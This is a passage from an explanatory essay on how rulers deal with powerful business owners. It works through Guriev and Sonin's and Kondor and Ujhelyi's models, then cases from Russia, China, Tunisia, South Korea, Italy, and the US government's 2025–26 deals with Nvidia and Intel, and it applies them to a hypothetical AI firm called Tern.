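Whatever the other does, each owner gets more by preying. Both therefore prey and get 2, although both would get 3 if they produced. A ruler could prevent the preying at a cost of 1. Call the payoff from producing u, the payoff when both prey r, and the cost of enforcement c. The total gain from enforcing property rights is then:

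D = 2u − 2r − c = 6 − 4 − 1 = 1

The owners can choose a weak ruler, whom either of them can remove alone, or a strong one, whom they can remove only together. In the model, a ruler's strength comes from popular support that does not depend on the owners.

A weak ruler leaves the two owners to prey on each other. If the ruler tried to stop them, one owner could remove the ruler and seize the other's property while the other was still producing, for a payoff of 4. To prevent this, the ruler would have to compensate both owners so generously that enforcement would no longer benefit the ruler.

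A strong ruler enforces property rights because a richer economy provides more to take. But this ruler needs the support of only one of the two owners to stay in office, so can take everything from the other. Neither owner knows in advance which of them it will be.

The choice therefore depends on how much the owners gain from order and how much of that gain they expect to keep. In Guriev and Sonin's June 2007 draft, they choose a strong ruler when:

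D ≥ ((1 − L)/L) × [r − K × B(1 − B)/(1 − B(1 − L))]

L is the owners' share of bargaining power, the chance in each period that one of them, rather than the ruler, proposes the terms. K is what each owner pays to replace a ruler. B, like d above, is the weight the owners and the ruler put on the next period. Guriev and Sonin's September 2007 draft has the same condition. In the published article, also called *Dictators and oligarchs*, Guriev and Sonin (2009) reach the same main conclusions: weak rulers do not limit preying, strong ones limit it but expropriate some owners, and owners sometimes choose a weak ruler even though a strong one would create more wealth.

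With K = 1 and B = 0.9, the owners' choice depends on their bargaining power as follows. The values are totals over all future periods, discounted to the present.

| | L = 0.6 | L = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from enforcement (D) | 1 | 1 |
| Gain needed to choose a strong ruler | 1.24 | 0.47 |
| Value to each owner under a weak ruler | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Value to each owner under a strong ruler | 18.7 | 22.1 |
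| Owners' choice | Weak | Strong |

At L = 0.6, replacing a weak ruler with a strong one would raise the combined value for all three players from 40 to 50. But the strong ruler would keep about 12.6, compared with 1.1 for the weak ruler, so the owners would be worse off. The owners put up with the preying because they cannot stop a strong ruler from taking more than the whole gain.

An outside threat can change the owners' minds. Suppose a hostile neighbour reduces the payoffs from both producing and preying by 1. Enforcement is still worth 1, but each owner now has less to lose to a strong ruler. At L = 0.6, the required gain falls from 1.24 to about 0.57, so the owners choose the strong ruler.

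The effect of having more owners is less clear. The June draft concludes that more owners make a weak ruler more likely, because a strong ruler whom the owners can remove only unanimously will expropriate all but one of them. In the September draft, the owners can pick a ruler whom any two of them can remove. That ruler can expropriate only one owner, so each owner's risk falls as the group grows, and a strong ruler becomes more attractive. The effect therefore depends on how many owners would have to act together to remove the ruler, which the number of firms in an industry does not determine.

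### Why the choice is hard to reverse

Either owner alone can remove a weak ruler, but removing a strong ruler takes both owners, and the ruler can pay one of them to refuse.

For example, suppose the owners have a strong ruler and their share of bargaining power has fallen to 0.5. Each owner's position is worth about 17.1. It would be worth 18.2 if they replaced the ruler with a weak one, even after paying for the change, so both want the ruler gone. But while the ruler stays, the ruler's position and either owner's are together worth about 32.9, so the ruler can give that owner more than 18.2 and still have plenty left. Each owner expects the other to take such an offer, so neither acts against the ruler.

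The owners chose a strong ruler because they could not cooperate with each other, and they cannot remove the ruler for the same reason. Guriev and Sonin compare the choice to an irreversible investment. If conditions change often, owners may pick a weak ruler even when a strong one would be better on average, because they can replace the weak one later.

### Russia from 1995 to 2003

Guriev and Sonin use Russia as their main example, so its history is not an independent test of their model. Seeing which parts of the model fit that history is still useful.

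In 1995, President Boris Yeltsin's government was short of money and very unpopular. Under a scheme called loans for shares, a few banks lent it money and took shares in large state companies as security. The government did not repay, and the banks sold the shares cheaply, mostly to themselves or their allies. A bank controlled by Mikhail Khodorkovsky acquired 78 per cent of the oil company Yukos in that year's auctions for about $310 million.

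The timing helped to make the bargain credible, so neither side had to trust the other very much. The banks could not sell the pledged shares until September 1996, after the presidential election. The Communist candidate might well have cancelled the scheme if he had won, so the bankers had a strong reason to help Yeltsin win, and they did.

Yeltsin in these years resembled the model's weak ruler. Boris Berezovsky, one of the bankers, boasted in 1996 that seven of them controlled half the economy. He had an interest in seeming powerful, but Guriev and Sonin cite an academic estimate that 22 business groups controlled 40 per cent of the economy in 2003. At first, the oligarchs gained by pushing aside the state and other shareholders. Once they had consolidated their holdings, they had more to gain from order, and most of them supported Vladimir Putin's campaign for president on a law-and-order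 platform.

Putin had wide popular support that he did not owe to Russia's leading businessmen. In July 2000, he met about twenty of them in the Kremlin. Nobody published an agreement, but observers generally describe an understanding that the owners could keep what they had acquired in the 1990s if they stayed out of politics. Two of the seven bankers on Berezovsky's list, including Berezovsky himself, soon went into exile.

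In October 2003, the authorities arrested Khodorkovsky, by then Russia's richest man. A court sentenced him to nine years in prison for fraud and tax evasion, and the state oil company Rosneft acquired Yukos's main production unit after a forced sale. Russia Matters' *Khodorkovsky Marks the Spot* calls the sentence a turning point for Russia's political and economic institutions under Putin.

There are two common explanations for the arrest. One is that Khodorkovsky broke the understanding of 2000 by funding opposition parties and lobbying parliament against the government's tax plans. The other is that higher oil prices gave the government more reason to seize Yukos. Prices had more than doubled since 1998, which made the company more valuable and increased state revenue, so the government had less need of any one owner's cooperation. The two explanations are compatible, because a deal is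 less useful to a ruler once the owner enters politics, and a higher oil price increases what the ruler can gain by ending it.

The other owners behaved much as the model predicts. Some protested, but no coalition formed that could threaten Putin, and most kept their companies by staying loyal. Punishing one supporter would have turned the rest against the ruler in Myerson's court, but the arrest in Russia probably made the other owners more obedient. An owner who might be next had more to gain from being useful than from joining a rebellion that the others might desert.

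The model fits Putin's rise to power less well. Yeltsin's circle selected him and voters elected him, during a war in Chechnya that made him popular. The oligarchs helped, but they did not choose between a strong ruler and a weak one, and some of them misjudged which kind they were getting. Guriev and Sonin suggest that a ruler's strength could grow with economic success, which would make it even riskier for owners to bring in a strong ruler.

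### Jack Ma and Ant Group

The Chinese state reduced the power of Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, without taking over his firm. Ma also controlled Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay and had become a huge source of consumer loans. On 24 October 2020, he criticised Chinese financial regulation in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later, two days before Ant's shares were due to start trading, the authorities suspended what would have been the largest share sale in history, worth more than $34 billion.

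Ma largely disappeared from public view. In April 2021, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. In January 2023, Ant announced a restructuring that cut Ma's share of the votes from more than half to about 6 per cent. He did not go to prison, and in February 2025 he sat in the front row when President Xi Jinping met the heads of leading private companies.

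The suspension may not have been a punishment. Ant arranged enormous numbers of loans while banks carried most of the risk, and regulators in many countries would have objected to that. But the suspension came so soon after Ma's speech that other owners had good reason to see a connection.

In Guriev and Sonin's terms, Xi was a strong ruler facing owners who could not act together. But in their model, a ruler who expropriates takes everything. China instead removed the founder's control of Ant and kept its staff, customers and software in place. This harms a ruler much less than a seizure that wrecks the company, so the founder's talent and reputation protected him less than he might have expected. Still, Alibaba lost more than half of its market value over the next two years, though slower growth and other regulations also contributed.

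The political scientist Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, sees a similar approach in Chinese AI. Kaire says that the state has disciplined independent technology entrepreneurs while promoting AI firms that share Xi's priorities, and that one of Xi's closest allies leads the commission overseeing the sector. Owners who owe their success to Xi could become a new base of support, making him less dependent on established party and military elites. Kaire adds that nobody yet knows how far this has gone.

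### Trump and Musk

Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Donald Trump in 2024, and for the first four months of the new administration he led its campaign to cut federal spending. His rocket company, SpaceX, was one of the government's most important contractors. The two men fell out publicly in June 2025, after Musk attacked the president's tax and spending bill.

On 5 June, Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts and subsidies. Shares in Tesla, Musk's car company, fell 14 per cent that day, reducing its market value by about $150 billion. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft, which was then the only American vehicle regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

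Trump did not carry out his threat either. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the Defense Department and NASA could not do without most of them. Musk announced a new political party that month but did little to build it. The two men shook hands at a memorial service in September, and in November Musk attended a White House dinner.

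This quarrel looks different from the Yukos case. Trump could have hurt Musk badly, as the fall in Tesla's shares suggests, but the government would have lost access to rockets it needed. Musk could have hurt the government too, but SpaceX would have lost its largest customer. Both men therefore had more reason to stop than to keep threatening each other.

Their mutual dependence probably explains only part of this. Contract law and the courts would have made a sudden cancellation difficult, and Musk's money was potentially useful to Republicans in the 2026 congressional elections. A US president also lacks many of the powers of a strong ruler in Guriev and Sonin's model. An American owner can sue the government, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

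### When the state cannot run the firm without its maker

Guriev and Sonin assume that a strong ruler loses nothing by expropriating an owner. This is roughly true of an oil field, because the oil remains after the owner has gone, but much less true of a company whose value depends on what its staff know.

Being hard to replace protects an owner from a patient ruler more than from a desperate one. Suppose a working firm would be worth 200 to the ruler, and the deal brings in 10 a year. Under the condition for keeping a deal, a patient ruler, with d = 0.9, leaves the firm alone if the gain from seizing it is less than 90. If 90 per cent of the firm's value survived a seizure, as it might with an oil company, the ruler would gain 180 and would take it. If only 30 per cent survived, the ruler would gain 60 and would leave the firm alone. For a desperate ruler, with d = 0.6, the limit is only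 15, so the ruler would seize the firm in both cases.

AI companies fall between these examples. The trained model is a set of files, and a government that seized the files and enough chips could keep using it. The government would find it harder to fix faults, adapt the model to new tasks and build a successor, because that work depends on engineers who might leave. A seized model would also lose value quickly if rivals elsewhere kept improving theirs.

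But the owner and the engineers are different people. If Tern's staff would keep working under a new boss, the president could do to the founder roughly what China did to Ma and lose very little. The founder is safe only if the engineers would leave with him, or if he personally controls something essential, such as access codes or a supply of foreign chips.

This protection may shrink as AI improves. If an AI system could do most of Tern's research and engineering, a president who seized it would need fewer engineers to cooperate. The founder might gain a different kind of leverage if the police or tax office had come to depend on Tern's AI and only he could change how it behaved. His position would then depend on whether he or the president could give the system orders that the other could not override, and the president would have a strong reason to settle this before either agency came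 to rely on it.

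## How favoured firms keep rivals out

Tern's licence makes it the government's only AI supplier, but other companies can still sell AI to the country's banks, hospitals and shops. The deal concentrates the whole AI industry only if the president also keeps those rivals out, and the president needs a reason to do that.

### Why a ruler limits the number of firms

In Kondor and Ujhelyi's model of industry capture, the ruler limits the number of firms so that they make enough profit for the ruler to take a share. If anyone could start a firm, new ones would keep opening until owners earned only as much as they could by working for a wage. Owners who then had to hand over a share would be better off working for a wage, so the ruler would get nothing.

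The ruler cannot take all of the extra profit. People can refuse to run a firm, so the ruler must leave them at least what they would earn as employees (the participation constraint). They can also hide profits or move them abroad, so the ruler must leave them at least as much as they could get away with (the enforcement constraint). Together, these give:

Amount the owners keep = the larger of f and (1 − h) × profit

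f is what the owners could earn in wages, and h is the share of the profit that the ruler can stop them from taking. A ruler with strong control over firms has a high h.

For example, a country might have 1,000 people, where each firm needs ten of them to run it and a worker earns 1. Customers spend 60 per cent of their income in the captured industries, firms in those industries charge twice their production costs, and h is 0.6. The model's equations give the following results.

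| Firms allowed | Profit per firm | Kept by each firm's owners | Ruler's total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (free entry) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 17 | 10 | 143 |
| 15 | 24 | 10 | 214 |
| 10 | 39 | 15 | 231 |
| 5 | 81 | 33 | 244 |

In the model, halving the number of firms from 30 to 15 brings the ruler 214. Cutting it again to 5 brings only 30 more, because each firm is then so profitable that its owners would run off with the money unless the ruler left them a large share. A ruler who cares about the public as well as money may therefore stop at about 15 firms. One who badly wants the extra money will go further, and the owners will become oligarchs who earn much more than they could elsewhere.

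Very rich owners can therefore be a sign that the ruler has a weak hold over them. If h were 0.3, the ruler would have to start paying owners extra once fewer than about 23 firms remained, and so would have less reason to shut out others. In Kondor and Ujhelyi's reading of Russian history, Yeltsin needed campaign money and had little power over the bankers, so he had to let them keep a lot, while Putin had more power and could leave them less. The model predicts that competition suffered under both presidents, though Kondor and Ujhelyi know of no formal test of this.

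The model leaves out two things that matter for AI. First, its firms never raise prices when rivals disappear, so customers lose only by having fewer products to choose from. A real monopolist would probably charge more too. Second, the ruler in the model wants money rather than technology. A president who depends on Tern's software has a good reason to keep a second supplier in business, because Tern's founder can demand less when the president has an alternative.

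### Developers, technology companies and AI firms

Rulers have a stronger hold over firms in some industries than in others. Kondor and Ujhelyi contrast a property developer, whose business depends on permits, with a technology company that sells abroad and could move to another country. The technology company's skilled staff can also leave, which would reduce what it can earn. The model implies that, other things being equal, rulers restrict competition most in the industries where they have the strongest hold. In this example, the developer faces fewer rivals than the technology company but gives the ruler more of its profit.

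Entry to the technology industry may be limited even if the ruler has no hold over it. In the model, a ruler who controls one industry also limits entry to another outside their control, because richer owners there spend more in the controlled industry. Kondor and Ujhelyi point to Morocco, which cut tariffs on European goods after 2000 and then introduced new labelling rules, shipping inspections and similar barriers. These barriers were most likely in industries with many firms close to politicians or the royal family, but they increased in every industry where tariffs had fallen.

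An AI company resembles both the developer and the technology company. Its data centres need land, building permits and a grid connection, and the company can't move them if it quarrels with the president. Its trained models and researchers can move much more easily, but only to places with enough chips and electricity, where the government may gain similar power over them.

Tern is much closer to the developer, since it buys power from a state utility and its main customer is the government. A company with data centres in several countries and millions of private customers would be harder to control. Under the model, we would therefore expect the fewest competitors in data centres and government systems, and more in AI software sold around the world. The size of the difference is a guess, because Kondor and Ujhelyi assume a value for h and do not measure it for any real company.

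### Ben Ali's family in Tunisia

Some of the best evidence on entry rules comes from Tunisia, where a revolution exposed a ruling family's businesses. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali was president from 1987 until he fled in January 2011. The new government confiscated the property of 114 people, including Ben Ali, his relatives and his in-laws. The property included at least 662 firms as well as houses, yachts and shares, and the confiscation commission valued it at about $13 billion, more than a quarter of Tunisia's GDP.

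Rijkers, Freund and Nucifora (2014), in *All in the Family*, matched the list of firms with tax records and a census of registered private firms outside farming. The list identified the family's firms directly, so the researchers did not need to match names, as Khwaja and Mian did in Pakistan. It omits friends who grew rich without joining the family, so it probably understates how much business depended on the president.

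Most of the 662 firms were tiny or inactive, and only 252 ever reported both sales and employees in the same year. The money was concentrated in a few large firms, and in 2010 the top ten alone accounted for about 4 per cent of the economy's output.

These large firms differed from others in the sectors where they operated. Tunisia's investment law, which Ben Ali amended with 25 decrees, required government permission to do business in some sectors, such as telecommunications, air transport and education. In many of the same sectors, foreigners who wanted a majority stake needed approval from a commission that the prime minister chaired. From 2005, the commission considered only two or three applications a year and approved about half. The family's shares in 2010 were as follows:

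| | Firms | Jobs | Output | Net profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole private economy | 0.2% | 1.7% | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| Sectors with both restrictions | 0.9% | 10.5% | 42.6% | 54.5% |
| Other sectors under the investment law | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 3.3% |

The family's 15.8 per cent share of net profits is high partly because so many Tunisian firms reported losses, which reduced the total. Among firms that made money, the family's share of profits was 10.8 per cent. The World Bank's *All in the Family, State Capture in Tunisia* (2014), a set of questions and answers about an earlier version of the study, gave a figure of 21 per cent, based on a list of 220 firms. All three figures are far above the family's share of jobs.

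Permits could keep out Tunisian competitors, and the limits on foreign ownership could push a foreign company into sharing its business with a local partner close to the president. Telecommunications had both restrictions, and the family's firms held 93 per cent of that market. A president who wanted to help Tern could likewise require foreign AI companies to sell through a licensed local partner, and license only Tern.

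Officials could also use permits against a business that was already open. Despite public protests, the education minister ordered the Bouebdelli School, where many of Tunisia's elite had studied, to close for breaking registration rules. People saw the school as a direct competitor of the International School of Carthage, which Ben Ali's wife had founded. The account comes from leaked US diplomatic cables, and Rijkers and colleagues treat it as anecdotal.

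In sectors with both restrictions, when the family's market share rose by 10 percentage points, the share of firms closing each year rose by about 0.6 points. Concentration also rose, by 0.09 on the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares and runs from near 0, for many small firms, to 1, for a monopoly. That is a substantial increase, since going from three equal firms to two raises the index by about 0.17. In other sectors, the family's growth had no significant link with closures or concentration.

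The evidence does not establish that the family wrote the rules to suit itself. Part of its success came from choosing sectors that were profitable for everyone, and its members may have been better at dealing with officials. The World Bank states outright in its questions and answers that the family manipulated the laws, but Rijkers and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with abuse. Who wrote the rules may not have mattered much to the president's competitors, because an old rule that requires a permit is as useful to a ruler's family as a new one if the ruler decides who gets the permit.

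### South Korea under Park Chung-hee

Unlike the firms owned by Ben Ali's relatives, South Korea's favoured firms had to show that they performed well. Park Chung-hee, a general who took power in a 1961 coup and ruled until 1979, nationalised the banks within months. By 1970 the state controlled about 96 per cent of the country's financial assets, and business groups such as Hyundai and Samsung needed cheap state loans to grow.

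Park's government used those loans to make the firms export. Firms that met their export targets could expect more credit, along with import licences and protection at home. If a firm ignored the government's plans, its bank might refuse to renew its loans, or tax inspectors might investigate its accounts. Ben Ali had the same kinds of favours and threats available, but Park tied his to export performance, which was hard to fake because foreign customers did not care who was friendly with the president.

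Exports were an imperfect test, since a company could sell at a loss abroad and recover the loss from customers at home, where import barriers protected it. Still, exports rose from under 1 per cent of GDP in 1959 to about 20 per cent in the early 1970s. Park does not deserve all the credit. According to the economist Westphal, the major reforms began before the coup, after the country's first president fell in 1960.

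South Korean industry became much more concentrated as the economy grew. *Superstars or Supervillains?* (Choi, Levchenko and colleagues, 2024) uses records of individual firms from 1972 to 2011 to examine whether the largest pulled ahead by becoming more productive or by getting better treatment. Most of their lead came from faster productivity growth. In the paper's model, built on these records, the top three firms in each sector contributed 20.8 per cent of GDP in 2011 through their exceptional performance relative to the average firm.

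This is good evidence that favoured firms can become very capable, but the favours may still have mattered. A firm that had cheap credit throughout would show no increase in favourable treatment, and that credit may have paid for the machinery that made it productive. Most of the period also came after Park's death. *The Plant-Level View of Korea's Growth Miracle and Slowdown* (Lee and Shin, 2023) measures how badly the country divided labour and capital between more and less productive factories, and finds that the problem eased slightly until 1983 and then grew substantially worse. Close ties between politicians and the business groups also persisted, and led to criminal trials after 2016.

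### Whether favoured firms fall behind

Patronage may not lead to control of advanced AI, because a firm that can rely on the president has less need to improve and may end up controlling an industry with second-rate technology. The Korean case bears on this objection.

Evidence for this comes from Italy, where local politicians may keep private jobs while in office. In *Connecting to Power*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023) combined records of firms, workers, politicians and patents from 1993 to 2014. They counted a firm as connected in any year when it employed a local politician. In their summary for Microeconomic Insights, also titled *Connecting to power*, they report that connected firms made up an average of 4.5 per cent of firms in each industry but accounted for a third of all employment.

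Within each local market, the leading firms employed more politicians per 100 office workers than their closest competitors and applied for fewer patents. This pattern is only suggestive, because a large firm might have fewer patents per employee for reasons unrelated to politics. Very close elections provide a more convincing test, because chance largely decided which firms were tied to the winners. Those firms were more likely to grow than firms tied to the losers, but their productivity did not grow faster.

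In the short run, the connections raised national output by an estimated 1.2 per cent by helping firms get past red tape. But protected firms innovated less and better firms had more trouble replacing them, which reduced the value of present and future output by 3 per cent. Both figures are rough estimates from a model. An Italian councillor can also offer a firm much less than a president can, so a president's favours might have a stronger effect, whether by making the firm complacent or by strengthening it.

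The leading Italian firms stayed in the lead. A firm that stops innovating loses its position only if a better rival can reach its customers, and political ties can keep that rival out.

Rulers may also prefer mediocre people. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a dictator choosing a deputy. An able deputy serves the dictator better but is also better at judging when a plot would succeed. A less able deputy can't tell, and so has more reason to stay loyal. Promises of reward don't solve the problem, because a dictator who is overthrown can't deliver them. Insecure dictators therefore tend to choose loyalty over competence. The political scientist Gehlbach, who is working on a related model in which the deputy can try to take the dictator's place, describes Egorov and Sonin's model as the first of this trade-off in autocracies.

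If staying in office is worth 1,000 to Tern's president, an extra 2 per cent chance of losing it this year is an expected loss of 20. The president will therefore choose a dull founder over a brilliant one who adds that much risk, unless the brilliant one is worth at least 20 a year more.

Most company owners are less dangerous to a ruler than a deputy with troops. Park Chung-hee of South Korea could tolerate capable industrialists because they had no soldiers and depended on loans from banks he controlled. The head of his own intelligence agency shot him in 1979. An AI supplier could be more dangerous than a shipbuilder if its software ran the police or the army's communications. A ruler might then want a loyal supplier for the security forces but the best one for everything else.

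### What this means for a firm at the frontier of AI

Korea's experience is more useful for understanding how countries adopt existing technology than how they develop new technology. *Industrialization and the Big Push* (Choi and Shim, 2026) found that temporary subsidies for adopting modern foreign technology drove the country's industrialisation in the 1970s. A steel or chemicals company could buy a process that already worked elsewhere, and officials could check whether the plant ran. A company at the frontier of AI has nobody ahead of it to copy, and officials may not know which of its research projects deserve more money. Consistent with this, research cited by Kondor and Ujhelyi found that undemocratic government can help growth in industries far from the technological frontier.

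But the favours an AI company needs can improve its technology. More chips and electricity let it run more experiments and train larger models, whereas a quicker building permit from an Italian mayor does little for a firm's research. Kondor and Ujhelyi also cite evidence that Chinese government investment in facial recognition raised the productivity of the AI firms involved. The state is an unusually important customer in this narrow field, but the evidence shows that political backing can improve a firm's AI as well as protect the firm from rivals.

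In their own model, firms under industry capture even invest more in productivity, because higher profits make it more rewarding to win customers. But those firms still compete with each other for customers. Tern has no competitor for government work, so the result gives little reason to expect the same from it.

A ruler could copy Park by backing two or three AI firms and giving the most computing power to whichever did best against foreign systems, on public tests or in sales abroad. The ruler could credibly threaten to cut off a failing firm as long as another could take over its work. With a single supplier, the ruler would have to accept poor software or go without. Keeping several capable firms would improve the technology but give more people a share of control over it.

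How much a favoured firm's technical lag matters also depends on which rivals the ruler can keep out. If the president of Tern's country banned foreign AI, Tern could dominate the country with a system well behind the best, but foreign companies would go on improving theirs. A ruler whose territory held most of the leading companies could slow the favoured firm's strongest competitors by refusing them permits and electricity.

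## Government deals with AI firms since 2025

Many of the leading AI companies are in the United States, so its president has more ways to influence the industry than almost any other ruler. Since 2025, Donald Trump's administration has taken a cut of chip sales, acquired shares in dozens of companies and reached personal understandings with the heads of the largest AI firms. Much of this resembles industrial policy, but parts look more like Tern's deal with its president.

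### Where AI has few suppliers

A threat to cut off supplies works best when the customer has no other supplier. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of each layer of the AI industry as of July 2026 using the Herfindahl index, on which a monopoly scores 10,000. US competition agencies treat markets that score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Layer | Leading share | Index | Number of equal suppliers with the same score |
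|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

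The industry becomes more concentrated further upstream, where firms make the machines and materials that everyone else needs. Akimitsu gives no concentration index for AI chips, but Nvidia sells about 86 per cent of them, and that share alone would put the index at around 7,400.

The figure for AI models is the least reliable. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, so it excludes people who use a chatbot directly. Counting by country instead of by company gives an index of about 5,500 for 2026, because nearly all developers of leading models are American or Chinese, although that figure is based on only 23 models. An AI developer has many competitors, but most are subject to either the American or the Chinese government.

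The US president does not control the most concentrated layers of the AI supply chain, because ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese and the gallium is in China. Akimitsu argues that competition authorities cannot reach these suppliers, so governments fight over them with export controls and subsidies. Nvidia, however, is based in California, and it is nearly as dominant in AI chips as TSMC is in packaging.

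Refusing to supply something can do far more damage than raising its price. If an input makes up 1 per cent of a product's cost, doubling the input's price raises the product's cost by about 1 per cent. Gallium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip, so chipmakers can afford to pay more for it, but they cannot make chips without it. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. A government that licenses chip exports has the same kind of power, and it can charge for a licence because it can refuse to grant one.

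The index does not measure control over who connects to the electricity grid first. Electricity has many suppliers, but a typical new US power plant now waits about five years to connect, up from less than two in 2008. Anyone who can move a company's project up the queue can offer that company a favour its competitors cannot simply buy elsewhere.

### Export licences for Nvidia and AMD

In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD from selling China the H20 and the MI308, AI chips less powerful than their best. In August, it let them resume, and the companies agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales. According to Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), Trump told reporters that he had wanted 20 per cent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down.

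In December 2025, Trump also allowed Nvidia to sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for 25 per cent of the sales. Huang described the bargaining to members of Congress a year later. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Trump first demanded 50 per cent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump decided on 25. Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift" and said the market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year.

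A rate that depends on how well one executive bargains with the president is not a general law, even if other companies later get the same terms. Huang seemed to recognise the difference. According to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026), he told the committees that he had never thought about whether the demand was appropriate, but that Nvidia would comply with a rule that went through proper procedures and covered the whole industry.

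The arrangement may also have been illegal. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law bars the government from charging fees for export licence applications. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Associated Press that a payment of 15 per cent of revenue was plainly a tax, even if officials called it a fee. He did not expect the arrangement to last.

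The administration avoided an export tax on Nvidia's H200 chips by having them pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China and collecting a 25 per cent import tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). An import tariff is easier to defend in court than an export tax, though a court might still ask what its purpose was.

It is unclear who would bring such a case. US courts generally require plaintiffs to show that the policy has harmed them. Nvidia has the clearest complaint because it makes the payments, but it would rather pay 25 per cent than lose the licence. A deal that both sides want can therefore survive even if its legal basis is weak.

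The administration defended H20 sales to China partly on security grounds. Trump called the chip obsolete, and Nvidia argued that selling to China would help make American technology the world's standard. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the renewed sales to a trade agreement over rare-earth magnets, which US manufacturers get mainly from China. If the export licences helped secure that agreement, they brought a benefit to the whole country.

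Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the top Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that the government should not gamble with national security to raise revenue. A payment to the Treasury does not make dangerous chips safer, and the government has no security reason to restrict the chips if they are harmless. The administration could reply that most exports carry some risk and a small one may be worth taking for money or magnets. But then officials should be able to say how large the risk is and why 25 per cent is enough to justify it.

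So far, the government has had little to collect. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Huang testified that Nvidia had never paid the government a fee or a share of revenue before the 25 per cent arrangement, which suggests that the earlier 15 per cent deal raised nothing from Nvidia.

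The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which first blocked Nvidia's H200 chip and then approved imports case by case. ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to about 100,000 under their US licences, but according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China. H200 sales to China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter it reported in August. The company wrote off $400 million of unsold stock and, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026), forecast no data-centre revenue from China.

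In November 2026, a House committee revealed that the Commerce Department had licensed the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the chips could have brought in about $17 billion, of which the US government would have got more than $4 billion. Nvidia had won over the US president, but his support was worth little unless the Chinese government also agreed to the sales.

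### The government's stake in Intel

Intel is the only US-based company that can manufacture advanced chips, but it had fallen far behind TSMC. In August 2025, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to Chinese companies. He then invited Tan to the White House, where they met for about 40 minutes, according to HWSW's Hungarian report *Részesedést követelhetett az Inteltől Trump az állami támogatásért* (2026). By 22 August, Intel had agreed to give the government 9.9 per cent of the company, and Trump had stopped calling for Tan's resignation.

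The government's leverage was $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won. Intel gave up the shares in return for this money, as Stan (2026) explains in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*. The shares were priced at $20.47 each, when they were trading at about $24.80. From the shareholders' point of view, Intel handed over nearly $11 billion of stock for funding it had expected to get without giving up any.

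The government also cancelled the profit-sharing and repayment conditions on an earlier $2.2 billion grant to Intel. Becoming a shareholder gave it good reason to want Intel to succeed, and private investors then invested too.

Documents from a shareholder lawsuit suggest that Intel had little choice. According to materials prepared for its board, a Commerce Department lawyer told the company's finance chief not to mistake the discussion for a negotiation. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) quotes the warning that "rejection will have consequences" and the advice that the board consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration". As recorded, the remarks combine a threat with the prospect of favour. They come from Intel's own notes, and the full record of the board meeting remains under seal, but nobody had an obvious reason to invent them.

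Intel shareholder Richard Paisner is suing both the company's board and the Commerce Department, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) lists the case, filed in a Delaware federal court in April 2026, as a challenge to a government agency's decision. A judge is due to hear it on 10 December. Nvidia has no wish to sue the government, but Paisner can, because Intel's shareholders may have lost money even if its managers were content with the deal.

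The government has less control over Intel than the size of its stake might suggest. It has no seat on Intel's board and no right to inside information, and it has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It might still influence Intel through the threats that led to the stake.

On paper, the government's investment was worth $42 billion in July 2026, nearly five times what it paid. Intel's shares fell by nearly 29 per cent in a single day later that year (The Straits Times, *Intel sued by shareholders following 29% stock plunge*, 2026), which will have erased much of that gain if the government still held the stake. The earlier rise does not measure the value of Intel's tie to the president, because AI pushed up the value of chipmakers in general over the same period.

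### A portfolio without a ledger

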